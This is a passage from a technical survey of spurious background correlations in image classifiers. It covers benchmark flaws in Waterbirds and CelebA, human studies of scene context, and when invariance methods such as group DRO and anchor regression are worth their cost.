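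Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels in Waterbirds and removed the pictures with extra birds. ERM then reached 80.8% in the worst group, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the corrections, because later papers report more than 60% for ERM even without them: Yadav and colleagues list 70.8%, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 74.9%. The corrections probably raise ERM's score by roughly 6 to 10 points. They still affect the comparison between methods, since group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected data, 8.5 points above ERM, while its lead in the 2025 paper's table is 16.5 points.

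The birds are also usually in the middle of the picture. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, cropped every picture to its central part, without locating the bird, and trained a linear classifier on features from the largest DINOv2 network. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.9%, higher than the 91.4% usually quoted for group DRO, which used a smaller network. Another method, which learns to mask out the background, scored 96.1% overall, but its worst-group accuracy was 100% on the 58 test pictures with the most central birds and 81.8% on the 58 with the least central. These last two figures are imprecise because some groups have fewer than 20 pictures in these subsets, but a method can apparently do well on Waterbirds partly by learning to focus on the middle of the picture.

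The pasted pictures may look unlike a pretrained model's training images for reasons unrelated to the correlation between bird and background. Hosseini and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on Waterbirds for multimodal language models. They still tested three, giving each a definition of "waterbird". A Qwen model recognised 94.6% of waterbirds on water and 81.4% on land, while LLaVA recognised 59.3% and 13.2%. Crude pasting alone can't explain these gaps, because the birds on matching backgrounds are pasted too. But a gull's scale or lighting may look wrong in a bamboo forest and not over the sea, and the group accuracies don't distinguish this effect from reliance on the background.

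The few training pictures in a rare group may also not represent it well. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed how benchmark pictures from the rare groups were divided between training and test. Leading methods failed badly, even though no noise or outside data was added. A high score on the standard split may therefore depend partly on how the pictures were divided.

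### Choosing settings with group labels

Using group labels to choose settings can matter more than the method itself. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list worst-group accuracies on CelebA for JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO, three methods that train without group labels. They list results with and without group labels in the validation set. JTT trains a network twice, and the second time gives more weight to the pictures it got wrong. LfF and CVaR DRO also focus on difficult examples.

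| Method | Settings chosen with group labels (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| LfF | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| ERM | – | 47.2 |

Without group labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training (ERM). Someone who had no group labels and chose JTT for its 81.1% would probably have done better with ERM.

This way of choosing settings is still common, but recent papers tend to disclose it. *DDB* (2025), which creates extra training pictures with an image generator, tuned its settings for the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* sorts methods by how much group information they need, and separates those that only tune on validation labels from those that also train on them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations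 and Label Noise* marks each method's use of training and validation labels. Scores from different categories are not directly comparable. Delzer and Bender point out that even methods with the same labels look better in the original papers than they would in practice, because those papers often validated on plenty of examples from the rare groups.

### Is there room left to measure progress?

The leading scores on Waterbirds are now too close to be good evidence of which method is better. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining, group DRO and their own method all scored between 91% and 93%, and group DRO's standard deviation was 1.3 points.

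Large pretrained networks can reach the same level without any correction. Rammohan and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear classifier to DINOv2's features of the whole picture and got 92.8%. Refitting it on equal numbers from each group raised this to 96.4%. But the worst-group accuracies on other datasets, shown in the table, were very different. The Spawrious column is for its hard "many-to-many" version, which pairs groups of dog breeds with groups of landscapes. In the MetaShift task, all the training cats are indoors and all the dogs outdoors, and the test reverses this. CLIP had no training on any of the datasets.

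| Classifier | Waterbirds (%) | Spawrious (%) | MetaShift, cats and dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small DINOv2, linear classifier | 72.7 | 25.0 | 56.0 |
| Largest DINOv2, linear classifier | 92.8 | 52.4 | 76.8 |
| Largest DINOv2, balanced groups | 96.4 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| CLIP, from captions alone | 46.9 | 82.1 | 88.8 |

CLIP is far behind on Waterbirds and ahead on both of the others, partly because it was not trained on the misleading pictures. Rammohan and colleagues also say that CLIP learned the words "cat" and "dog" well in pretraining. It may well have learned "waterbird" and "landbird" less thoroughly, since they are unusual in captions, in which case Waterbirds is partly a test of CLIP's vocabulary.

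CelebA may also have little use left as a test. Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether the people in its photographs had blond hair. The model was right for 96.6% of blond men, a group on which ordinary classifiers often score below 50%. It was right for only 74.8% of women labelled as not blond, but the labels are unreliable, and in many of the disputed pictures people could not tell the hair colour either.

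Waterbirds can still distinguish between methods for some networks. With a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 65.9% for a large CLIP model and 7.9% for a small one, though both averaged above 93%. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) got 61.6% from a CLIP model and 67.4% from SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. When they removed from the training set every bird that was not on its usual background, the scores fell to 24.5% and 21.9%.

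Zaazou and Thomas's own method does well on this harder version, reaching 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2. It first trains the model to give each object the same features on many random backgrounds. This training uses birds and scenes from CUB and Places, the two collections from which Waterbirds was built, which makes the test easier. A control model trained on the same composites with ordinary labels reached 71.4% with CLIP, so much of the gain came from the pictures rather than the method. They also tested the models on real photographs from CounterAnimal, again with no exceptions in training. On these, the CLIP control reached only 43.9% in the worst group when distinguishing ptarmigans from prairie chickens.

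## Does the background carry information that a classifier should use?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people recognise objects more easily in scenes where those objects belong. Networks can also gain accuracy from the scene, although researchers designed most of the tests described so far on the assumption that relying on the background is a fault. A classifier that ignores the background gives up this gain, and how much it loses depends largely on how clearly the picture shows the object.

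### What a fitting scene does for people

*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reviews the early experiments. In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene and then, very briefly, a drawing of an object. They identified the object most often when it suited the scene, less often when they had seen no scene, and least often when it did not suit the scene.

In *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982), people read a name, such as "fire hydrant", looked at a scene for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether the object at a marked place was the one named. The object either had its normal relation to the scene or broke one or more of five rules. A hydrant might float in the air, have a building show through it, stand in a kitchen, sit on top of a mailbox, or be larger than a building. All of these violations except the show-through made people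 slower and less accurate. A hydrant in a kitchen was no harder to detect than one on a mailbox in a street, so people were using the arrangement of objects as well as the type of scene. Pasting an object onto a random background can break several of these rules at once.

Some of this effect may have come from guessing. When the named object was absent, people said "yes" more often if it would have suited the scene, as a sofa suits a living room. Biederman and colleagues had averaged these false alarms over all scenes, which made people look better at detecting fitting objects than they were. Davenport recounts that when Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson counted false alarms separately for fitting and unfitting objects in 1998, the advantage of fitting scenes disappeared.

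Davenport and Potter tried to rule out guessing in a 2004 study. They pasted objects into 28 photographs, showed each picture once for 80 milliseconds, and asked twelve people to type the object's name. People named 82% of the objects in fitting scenes but only 68% when the researchers had swapped objects between scenes. In 168 trials with unfitting scenes, only one person typed the object that would have fitted. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated the advantage of fitting scenes.

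However, another group named 91% of the same objects on plain white, so objects were harder to recognise in a fitting scene than with no scene. Davenport suggests that the white background gave the object a clearer outline. The 14-point difference therefore measures how much worse a wrong scene is than a fitting one, and doesn't show that a fitting scene helps.

*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people, who detected changes more slowly and told objects apart less accurately when the objects fit the scene. Perhaps a scene helps people name the kind of object while they take in less of its detail.

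### Do misleading scenes fool people too?

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2020), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten experiments with photographs from COCO. People saw a box marking where the object would appear, then saw the picture, usually for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word for the object. The smallest objects spanned about one degree of the visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. People were 4.7 times as accurate at naming these objects when they saw the whole photograph as when they saw only the object. For objects about eight times as wide, they were only 1.1 times as accurate with the whole photograph.

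The help came from what the scene contained and how it was laid out. Moderate blurring of the surroundings made no difference, but cutting the picture into 16 or 64 pieces and shuffling them lowered accuracy. A texture with the same low-level statistics as the scene didn't help and was slightly harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists people's accuracy on these pictures alongside that of CRTNet, a network that receives a close-up of the object and the whole picture as separate inputs. A "fitting" background comes from another photograph of the same class of object, and an "unfitting" one from a photograph of a different class, much as in MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

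| Object width (degrees) | Viewer | Original photograph | Object only | Pasted, fitting | Pasted, unfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | People | 56.0 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5–1 | CRTNet | 50.2 | 17.4 | 43.9 | 10.6 |
| 1.75–2.25 | People | 66.8 | 38.9 | 48.6 | 22.3 |
| 1.75–2.25 | CRTNet | 78.4 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| 3.5–4.5 | People | 78.9 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 38.8 |
| 3.5–4.5 | CRTNet | 91.5 | 76.6 | 87.3 | 51.1 |
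| 7–9 | People | 88.7 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| 7–9 | CRTNet | 92.9 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 66.4 |

People make more mistakes when the context misleads them, at least when they see an image only briefly. They recognised 77.4% of the largest objects with almost no surroundings, but 59.0% when the objects were pasted onto unfitting backgrounds. The pasting accounts for some of that drop, because they also did worse when the objects were pasted onto fitting backgrounds (70.7%). From fitting to unfitting backgrounds, which is the comparison the background gap uses, accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points for people and 21.3 for CRTNet.

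By this measure, CRTNet depended on the background more than people did at every object size. The largest objects give the fairest comparison, since people recognised so few of the smallest pasted objects that their accuracy could hardly fall further. DenseNet, a network that received only the close-up, lost 3.7 points on the largest objects, so most of CRTNet's loss probably came from scenery outside the close-up. The comparison is still rough because people could type any word, while the networks chose from 55 classes. Bomatter and colleagues consider a completely fair comparison close to impossible.

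They also tested people on computer-generated rooms in which they enlarged one object to two, three or four times its normal size. Larger objects are usually easier to recognise, but people were worse at recognising the enlarged objects than the same objects at normal size.

### When the object alone is not enough

Parikh, Zitnick and Chen, in *Exploring Tiny Images*, varied how much detail of the object was visible by shrinking photographs from about 320 pixels across to 32. Eleven people then labelled outlined regions, choosing from 21 categories, and were not limited to a brief glimpse. A program did the same task using each region's colour and texture, along with statistics about which things appear together, where, and at what relative size. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

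| | 32 pixels, region only | 32 pixels, whole picture | Full size, region only | Full size, whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 89 | 96 | 98 |
| Program | 65 | 78 | 86 | 89 |

Context added 23 points for people and 13 for the program on the tiny pictures, but 2 or 3 points at full size. People labelled 67% of the tiny regions correctly even when the region was blank, although its outline was still visible and sometimes revealed the answer.

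In one picture, the program first labelled a small car "cat". Cats rarely appeared with roads, trees and sky in the training data, so the program changed the label to "building" based on statistics about which things appear together. It then used statistics about size to change the label to "car", because the object was too small for a building. Context corrected the label here, as intended, but the same steps could mislabel a real cat on a road as a car.

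A simple model explains why context matters most when the object is unclear. Suppose that, among pictures of the same animal, the animal's appearance o and the background b vary independently. Bayes' rule then gives

P(cow | o, b) / P(camel | o, b) = [P(o | cow) / P(o | camel)] · [P(cow | b) / P(camel | b)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the animal and the second is the evidence from the scene. If 85% of the animals on grass are cows, the second bracket is 17/3. In a sharp picture of a camel, the animal's appearance might be 1,000 times as likely for a camel as for a cow, so the probability of a cow is below 1% despite the grass. If the picture is so blurred that the appearance is only twice as likely for a camel, the grass makes a cow the more probable answer, at 74%.

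Besides blur, Parikh and colleagues list distance, hidden parts, categories whose members vary greatly in appearance (such as clothes), and categories that look alike (such as television screens and computer monitors). Sharper pictures would fix blur but would not separate categories that look alike. If two screens look identical and differ only in their surroundings, a classifier whose output is perfectly invariant to background has to give them the same label.

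Objects in peripheral vision are another unclear case. Wijntjes and Rosenholtz (2018), in *Context mitigates crowding*, asked people to name objects in ordinary photographs while looking at a point 10 degrees away. People named 40.9% of the objects when they saw only the object, precisely cut out, and 38.6% when they saw only its surroundings. In a separate experiment, people named 45.2% of the objects through a window that just fitted the object and 70.1% through one five times as wide. Wijntjes and Rosenholtz conclude that, ideally, recognition would not work on objects already separated from their backgrounds.

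### How much the background adds for a network

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, measured what a network can learn from the object and the background separately. They trained one copy of AlexNet, an early deep network, on whole ImageNet pictures, a second on pictures cropped to the object, and a third on pictures with a black rectangle over the object. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible labels would be right 0.1% of the time.

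| Trained on | Whole pictures (%) | Objects (%) | Backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 58.2 | 50.7 | 3.8 |
| Objects | 33.4 | 60.8 | 1.4 |
| Backgrounds | 4.3 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

The 14.4% shows that backgrounds carry information about the label, although the size and shape of the black rectangle probably contributed, as they did in ImageNet-9. But the network trained and tested on objects scored slightly higher (60.8%) than the one trained and tested on whole pictures (58.2%), with fewer than half as many training pictures. Cropping had enlarged the object, which seems to have helped more than removing the background hurt. Cropping also more than halved Beery and colleagues' error rates, even at familiar cameras.

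Zhu and colleagues then added together the outputs of the object and background networks, which raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.8%. With an object network trained on more pictures, adding the background network raised accuracy from 61.3% to 62.5%. So when the object's location is already known, the background adds only about 1 point on ImageNet, where objects tend to be large. Xiao and colleagues thought the background was necessary for far more pictures, 35%, but a network trained on whole pictures can come to depend on scenery that adds little to the accuracy of a network trained on objects.

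Combining the stronger object network with the whole-picture network helped more, raising accuracy to 65.6%. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gain is not just the usual benefit of averaging several predictions. However, they checked this by averaging one network's predictions over more crops of each picture. They did not compare the combination with two separately trained whole-picture networks, so averaging may still explain part of the gain.

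### Informative in training and informative in use

The gains that Zhu and Parikh measured all come from test pictures drawn from the same collections as the training pictures. They establish that

P_train(Y | o, b) ≠ P_train(Y | o)

which means that the background adds something to the object where the training data came from. To justify using the background elsewhere, one also needs

P_use(Y | o, b) ≈ P_train(Y | o, b)

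and no accuracy on a random test split can establish this. Suppose the classifier from the model above moves to a region where 85% of the animals on grass are camels. For the blurred picture it still gives "cow" a probability of 74%, but the correct figure is now 8%. Its answer on the sharp picture stays right. The hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays was a strong clue by the first condition and useless by the second.

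This objection does not prove that context will mislead a classifier. Monitors may well still be behind keyboards in every office where the classifier runs, but someone has to support that claim with knowledge or data about those offices.

### What removing a spurious feature can cost

Removing a feature can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when the feature adds no information about the label. Earlier work attributed such losses to the object's own features being too noisy or being damaged by the removal. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that accuracy can also fall when neither is true.

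In their simplest example, two core features determine the label y, and the spurious feature s is also a combination of them:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models.

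- Without s, the rule is 2z₁. It gives z₂ a weight of 0, because z₂ never varied in training.
- With s, the rule is z₁ + s, whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. Since s contains z₂, this rule amounts to 2z₁ + αz₂.

The true weight of z₂ is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, the rule that uses s is closer to the truth, so removing s increases the error. If α is negative or above 4, removing s reduces the error. We cannot tell from the training example which case applies.

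Removal can also help one group and hurt another. Suppose there is a third core feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and again only z₁ varies in training. The rule with s amounts to 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct weight on z₂ but the wrong sign on z₃. Removing s therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and benefits one whose members differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang proved that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the data are balanced so that s and the label are independent.

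They found similar effects in small neural networks. They trained a network on 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The table gives the network's accuracy with and without that feature.

| Group | Share of pictures (%) | With earrings feature (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
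| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by 1 point but raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points. This is a large improvement in group robustness, so the warning in the title applies mainly to average accuracy and to the groups that the correlation had favoured.

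The experiment is only loosely comparable to removing a background, because the earrings feature was a separate input and the photograph still showed any earrings when the researchers withheld that feature. The loss also depends on training data being scarce. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the difference between the two networks shrank as the number of training examples grew.

Khani and Liang also found a way to avoid most of the loss in average accuracy. They used the network with the earrings feature to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a network without the feature on those photographs and the original 1,000. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy on the worst group was 58.7%, which preserved nearly all of the earlier gain.

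### The appeal to human vision

People use context and still recognise objects reliably in daily life, which some researchers take as a reason for machines to use it too. This does show that a system can benefit from context without becoming unreliable. Parikh and colleagues' volunteers labelled 96% of regions at full resolution without seeing the surroundings, so they needed context mainly when the object was unclear. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which context should have more influence when the object's appearance is less informative.

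Trained networks often weigh objects and backgrounds differently from people. ClarifAI missed cows by the sea that any person would recognise, and Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had learned good features of birds but gave more weight to the background. Zhu and colleagues compared people and networks after merging ImageNet's labels into 127 classes. Given only the object, people were right 81.3% of the time and the network 75.3%. Given only the background, people were right 18.4% of the time and the network 41.7%. The network had trained on hundreds of thousands of backgrounds with the objects hidden, which people never do, but the result shows that a network can classify images from the background alone much more accurately than people can.

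People's reliability also depends on being able to look again. In the experiments where unfitting scenes misled them, they had at most 200 milliseconds to look. Someone unsure about an object at the edge of vision can normally turn to face it, but an image classifier normally has to answer from a single picture.

A network with access to context does not necessarily use it as people do. Bomatter and colleagues compared the accuracy of networks and people across twelve conditions in their computer-generated rooms, including floating, misplaced and enlarged objects. CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. For CATNet, an earlier network that also combines the object with its surroundings, the correlation was 0.36, lower than the 0.66 for DenseNet, which received almost none of the surroundings.

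## When is ignoring context the best policy?

Suppose two classifiers have to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. In 80% of the pictures the animal is clear, and both classifiers always recognise it. In the other 20% the animal is so blurred or distant that its appearance gives no clue. The first classifier is invariant to the background, so it tosses a coin on these ambiguous pictures and scores 90% everywhere. The second follows the background, but only when the animal is ambiguous: it then answers "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand. If the background fits the animal in a share q of the pictures, clear or ambiguous, this context-using classifier has an accuracy of

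80% + 20% · q

The table adds a third classifier, which always goes by the background. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| | Invariant | Background when ambiguous | Background always |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| q = 0.5 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| q = 0.1 | 90 | 82 | 10 |
| Worst group | 90 | 80 | 0 |

The context-using classifier does worst on cows on sand and camels on grass, where it gets every ambiguous picture wrong. Its accuracy on these two groups is 80%, however rare they are. At q = 0.9, its average accuracy is 8 points higher than the invariant classifier's, but its worst-group accuracy is 10 points lower. Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, would select the invariant classifier even if only one picture in ten thousand had the wrong background and the context-using classifier were therefore right on 99.998% of pictures.

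Following the background raises average accuracy whenever q is above 0.5, so the link between animal and landscape can weaken a great deal before relying on it does harm. If q falls from 0.9 in training to 0.6 in use, the context-using classifier still scores 92%. The invariant classifier is more accurate only if the link reverses. IRM rejects a feature for a much smaller change. In the example of the two countries, the landscape fits the animal 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so the background fails the IRM test. Yet following it on ambiguous pictures would give overall accuracies of 96% and 98%.

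A developer who is unsure of q can use its expected value, because the accuracy of the classifier that uses context rises linearly with q. If there is a 90% chance that q is 0.9 and a 10% chance that it is 0, its expected value is 0.81 and that classifier's expected accuracy is 96.2%. The invariant classifier is the better choice only for a developer who values its higher guaranteed accuracy (90%, against 80%) over higher expected accuracy.

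Most classifiers output probabilities, so they can give the background partial weight. Suppose the developer knows only that q will lie between 0.7 and 0.95. For an ambiguous animal on grass, the probability of "cow" that minimises the worst-case expected cross-entropy loss is 0.7, the end of the range nearest to 0.5. If the range includes 0.5, this probability is 0.5, which ignores the background. Full invariance is therefore the cautious choice when the correlation may vanish or reverse, but it wastes information when the developer can rule that out.

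### If the correlation can change without limit

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to rule out very little. Their stated goal was to minimise

max over e in E_all of Rᵉ(f)

where E_all contains every environment that valid changes to the same causal system could produce. They include hypothetical ones, such as an environment where someone has switched off the Sun.

The best predictor for such a wide set of environments is the one based on the label's direct causes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) state in *Anchor regression* that, for linear models, the rule with the smallest worst-case error uses the causal coefficients if interventions of any strength can occur on any variable except the label. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) extends this to nonlinear relations. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) explain in *Weighted Risk Invariance* that any other rule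 fails because a linear regression that puts any weight on spurious features can have an arbitrarily large loss when the relation between those features and the label can change greatly.

This reasoning is weaker for classification accuracy. The accuracy of the context-using classifier above cannot fall below 80%, because the background never changes its answer when the animal is clear, whereas the classifier that always goes by the background can fall to 0%. The value of invariance therefore depends on how a classifier would otherwise use context and on how far the context can shift.

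Wong and colleagues also point out that an invariant predictor's worst-case loss depends on the hardest inputs. The invariant classifier scores 90% only when 20% of the pictures are ambiguous. At a foggy site where 60% are ambiguous, it would score 70%. The context-using classifier would score 94% there if q were 0.9 and 46% if q were 0.1, so poor visibility makes context more useful but also riskier to rely on.

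### Guarding against shifts of a limited size

Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider exact invariance too conservative, because real changes are rarely arbitrarily large. Their method, anchor regression, lets the developer choose how large a change to prepare for. It predicts a number Y from measured variables X with a linear rule b, and it requires an "anchor", a variable that records a source of variation in the training data, such as each patient's hospital.

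When the anchor divides the data into environments, write wₑ for the share of the data in environment e. Write μₑ(b) for the average residual there (the average of Y minus the prediction) and σₑ²(b) for the variance of the residuals. Anchor regression is then the problem

minimise over b: Σₑ wₑ · σₑ²(b) + γ · Σₑ wₑ · μₑ(b)²

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least-squares regression. A larger γ pushes the average residual towards zero in every environment but makes predictions within each environment less precise. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects. Under that method's assumptions, this limit is the fully invariant, causal rule.

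In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H is unobserved and has variance 1, as do both noise terms. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. But a high X also suggests a high H, much as grass suggests a cow, and a high H raises Y further. Ordinary regression includes this association, so its coefficient is 5/3. The general solution for the coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

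The clue is misleading when something changes X without changing H. The table shows the expected squared error, calculated from the same equations, when a fixed shift replaces A.

| Shift in X | Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Causal rule (γ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

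Of these three rules, ordinary regression is best for shifts up to about 1.5, anchor regression with γ = 5 for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal rule for larger shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, the anchor regression objective equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts in the same directions as those in the training data and up to √γ times as large. For γ = 5, this limit is about 2.24 times.

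Which variable shifts also matters. In a second example, where H shifts instead of X, the causal rule had a larger error than ordinary regression at every size of shift. Similarly, ignoring the background does not protect a classifier if the animals themselves look different in the new place.

Anchor regression also has difficulty with rare, large shifts. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example in which 90% of the training data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and the other 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. Anchor regression covers the rare shifts only if γ is at least 10, but that setting also protects against shifts of size 3 in the common direction, where none larger than 1 has occurred. This extra caution makes predictions worse in the common environments. Londschien replaces the average in the second term of the objective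 with an average over the worst-affected environments, which covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. Unlike group DRO, this method does not give an environment more weight merely because its data are noisy.

Anchor regression does not transfer directly to photographs, since its guarantee assumes linear relations and a change from grass to sand has no obvious size. The closest thing to a large practical test is *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method to decision trees and used the medical records of 400,000 patients from nine databases. One task was to predict creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, a day ahead at hospitals outside the training data. With a good choice of γ, the tree version lowered the squared error by about 1% in four of the databases. The reduction was about 3%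 for a Chinese children's hospital, which differed most from the training hospitals.

These gains depend on choosing a suitable γ. The researchers tried to choose it the usual way, by leaving out each training database in turn and keeping the γ that worked best on the ones left out. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most dissimilar ones. A developer can't tell from the training hospitals how far an unseen hospital will differ from them, and so needs some outside knowledge of the likely shifts.

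### Unknown places, opponents and rare groups

The case for the strict requirement is clearest when the developer cannot put a range on q, for example because anyone can download the model.

This ignorance need not last once the model is in use. If clear and ambiguous pictures have the same mix of backgrounds, the operator of a new camera can estimate q from the clear ones, where the classifier always recognises the animal. A small amount of local data can also be as useful as much more data from elsewhere. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted creatinine as well as the anchor models trained on the other databases.

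Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how much labelled data a developer needs from a new place in linear regression. The developer has n labelled examples from that place and k candidate predictors, each based on a set of features that may be invariant. Under some conditions, the developer can match the best candidate if its expected error in the new place is lower than the others' by at least about log(k)/n. If the differences are smaller, no method can reliably do so. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the new place is very unlike the old ones.

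Kostin and colleagues also give two reasons why ERM frequently beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. First, it is usually impossible to tell from the training environments which features are invariant. Second, a predictor restricted to invariant features may perform poorly in the setting where people use it, as the invariant classifier's 8-point disadvantage at q = 0.9 illustrates.

Expecting the worst case is more reasonable when an opponent chooses the background. A seller trying to get a banned item past a marketplace's image filter can photograph it against a backdrop the filter associates with harmless goods, so q is 0 for that seller's pictures. If the seller can also make every picture ambiguous, the context-using classifier misses all the banned items, while the invariant one still catches half.

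*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) analyses such situations for measured variables rather than pixels. In its example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Customers who see the prices may add safety features, which reduces claims, or choose another colour, which changes only the prediction. The recommended predictor uses the causes of the outcome and any of the outcome's effects that customers cannot influence, directly or indirectly. It is therefore invariant to what customers can change, and it keeps the rest of the context.

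Kühne and colleagues proved that this predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error if the opponent can make the features under their influence useless as clues. Otherwise, another predictor can have a lower worst-case error. In their counterexample, the label is a coin toss and a feature copies it exactly, unless the opponent turns on a switch that makes the copy wrong with probability p. The invariant predictor ignores the feature and always predicts 50%, for a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the feature has an error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 when p is 0.1, whatever the opponent does. A developer should therefore consider how much an opponent could reduce a background's usefulness as a clue before deciding to ignore it.

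Invariance can be the better policy even if q is known and stable, when mistakes on a rare group are especially harmful. In 1,000 pictures at q = 0.9, the context-using classifier makes 20 mistakes, all on animals with unusual backgrounds. The invariant classifier makes 100, with 10 on those animals and 90 on the rest. Invariance therefore prevents 10 mistakes on unusual pictures but adds 90 on usual ones, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake on an unusual picture is more than nine times as harmful. That is plausible for a network that detects collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them, because the patients it misses are the untreated ones.

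Some people would object to unequal error rates whatever the total harm, particularly when the groups are groups of people. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating such groups as environments, so that the best way to treat individuals with similar relevant features is the same in each. In the cow and camel example, though, half of the gap closes because accuracy in the common groups falls from 100% to 90%. Khani and Liang also found that removing one misleading feature can make a model more susceptible to others. A group that gains from the removal may therefore lose in some other way.

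### Do labels made by people settle the matter?

"Invariant Risk Minimization", which proposed IRM, also gives a reason to think that image classifiers may not need it. The paper ends with a dialogue between two invented students, Eric and Irma. Irma recalls causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that P(Y | X) often stays the same across environments when X causes Y and often varies when X is an effect of Y. Schölkopf puts digit recognition in the second category, because the writer had a digit in mind before drawing it.

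Eric disagrees because, in most image datasets, people label the pictures after looking at them, so the pixels cause the label. If this process is nearly deterministic and works the same way everywhere, P(Y | X) is stable, and ERM has a good chance of learning it without any penalty for variation between environments.

Other researchers assume that causation runs from the object's class to the image. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) argues that the real cow and pasture cause the pixels, and treats human labelling as a separate process. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) adds that changing an image does not necessarily change its label, while changing the object's class almost always changes the image.

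Eric seems to use "label" to mean what an annotator wrote, while the others seem to mean the object that was actually photographed. These are the same when the picture is clear, so the dispute matters mainly for ambiguous pictures. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) note in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that people may rely on the background when the object is blurred, though the paper describes this as rare.

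If annotators label every ambiguous animal on grass "cow" and every one on sand "camel", the context-using classifier matches every label and appears to score 100% in every environment. Where q is 0.1, it actually classifies only 82% of the animals correctly. The invariant classifier appears to score 90%, which is its true accuracy. Because the labels are stable across environments, ERM would look safe here even though it isn't. To detect the errors, an analyst needs labels from another source, such as the next frame from the same camera. The dialogue makes an exception for cases like an X-ray labeled from a biopsy, because the label then does not come from the picture.

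Besides stable and correct labels, Eric's argument assumes that the new pictures resemble some of the training pictures, that there is enough data for the size of the network, and that the network can fit the labels.

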